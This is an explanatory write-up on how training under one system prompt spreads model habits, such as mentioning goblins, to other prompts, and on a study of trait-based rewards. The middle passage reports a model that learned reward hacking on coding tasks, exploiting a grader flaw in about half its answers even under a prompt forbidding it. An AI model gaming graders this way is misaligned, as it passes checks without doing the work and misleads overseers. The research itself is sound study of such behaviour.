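Models trained only with a system prompt showed the habit almost only under that prompt. When a model already mentioned goblins by default, the same training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. The models in the last row also had more goblin training in total, so a fairer comparison would give the models in the second row two rounds of training with their system prompt. But a second round seems unlikely to explain the difference between 0.4% and 68.0%.

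If OpenAI's models behave similarly, the Nerdy training alone might not have spread the goblin habit far. Reused answers could have introduced the habit into the default setting, and further Nerdy training would then have strengthened it everywhere. This fits OpenAI's account of a loop, but the Nerdy training used reinforcement learning, which Zhao and colleagues did not test with goblins.

Their explanation is that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt. If so, the effects of training should spread further when the training prompt puts the model in a state close to that default. They measured closeness by comparing the network's average internal activity with and without each prompt. Across four behaviours and 15 training prompts, the effects tended to spread less widely when the prompt put the model further from its default. The average correlation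 was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

They also tested this by teaching a model, before the goblin training, to respond under the nerdy prompt as it did by default. This removed most of the distance between the prompt and the default, but the gap between the goblin rate under that prompt and elsewhere fell only from 61.9 to 51.3 percentage points. Earlier goblin training in the default setting had reduced the average gap from 63.5 to 4.8 points. For this habit, what the model had already learned to do by default mattered much more than how close the prompt was to the default.

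Zhao and colleagues trained a model on goblin answers under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", and the habit appeared in 39.4% of answers under other prompts. Adding a penalty for changing the model's default responses reduced this to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed high.

A separate experiment used reinforcement learning to study a different behaviour, *reward hacking*, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the task properly. During training, the model worked on coding problems under one system prompt, and the grader could give full marks to wrong answers. After training, the model exploited this flaw in 49.8% of answers under the same prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade doing so, compared with 0% before training. These percentages are averages over three seeds.

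Reinforcement learning under one prompt can therefore change behaviour under others. The behaviour and the prompt also differed from those in the fine-tuning experiments, so this experiment does not show that reinforcement learning spreads habits further than fine-tuning does. In those fine-tuning experiments, reward hacking already spread more easily than goblins, reaching 27.0% under other prompts after training with a system prompt alone.

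### Changing only the reward

A larger study separated the effect of a reward from the effect of the tasks that came with it. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI models on 95% ordinary reinforcement-learning data. The other 5% was conversations in fields such as health, law and business, with rewards for traits such as honesty and caution about irreversible harm. They also trained a baseline model on ordinary data alone, with the same amount of computation.

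The model with the new conversations did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 tests of alignment, safety and health, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant. The average gain on 16 tests built from real user data was 3.6 points.

In another run, the extra 5% contained only health conversations. Training on them improved the model's results on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test of reward hacking in code, where a higher score means less hacking, the model's score rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

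The most useful comparison for an investigator is a model trained on the same mixed conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. The conversations alone were therefore not enough to produce the broad change, which depended on the reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe this control only for the mixed conversations, so it does not separate the effects of the reward and the conversations in the health-only run.

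They also checked whether the model was simply refusing more often. Refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests. But when they counted only questions that both models had answered, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

The paper's main weakness is that it appears to compare one run per condition. Its error bars show only variation between test samples, so another seed might give a larger or smaller effect.

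A controlled run of this kind can establish that a chosen reward changes behaviour beyond the tasks where it applies, but not which of a deployed model's many rewards caused a habit that users have already noticed. In its audit, OpenAI could search for the responsible reward in the training that produced the habit, but could not show how the model would have behaved without it. The audit also depended on knowing which words to look for, and OpenAI added raccoons and pigeons to the list only after investigating goblins and gremlins.

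The two methods work best in sequence. Once an audit has singled out the Nerdy reward, an investigator could continue training saved copies of the model on the same Nerdy tasks. At least five copies would keep the original reward, and an equal number would get a playfulness reward that gave the same score whether or not a creature appeared. The investigator would then count mentions of goblins in each group's responses without the Nerdy prompt.
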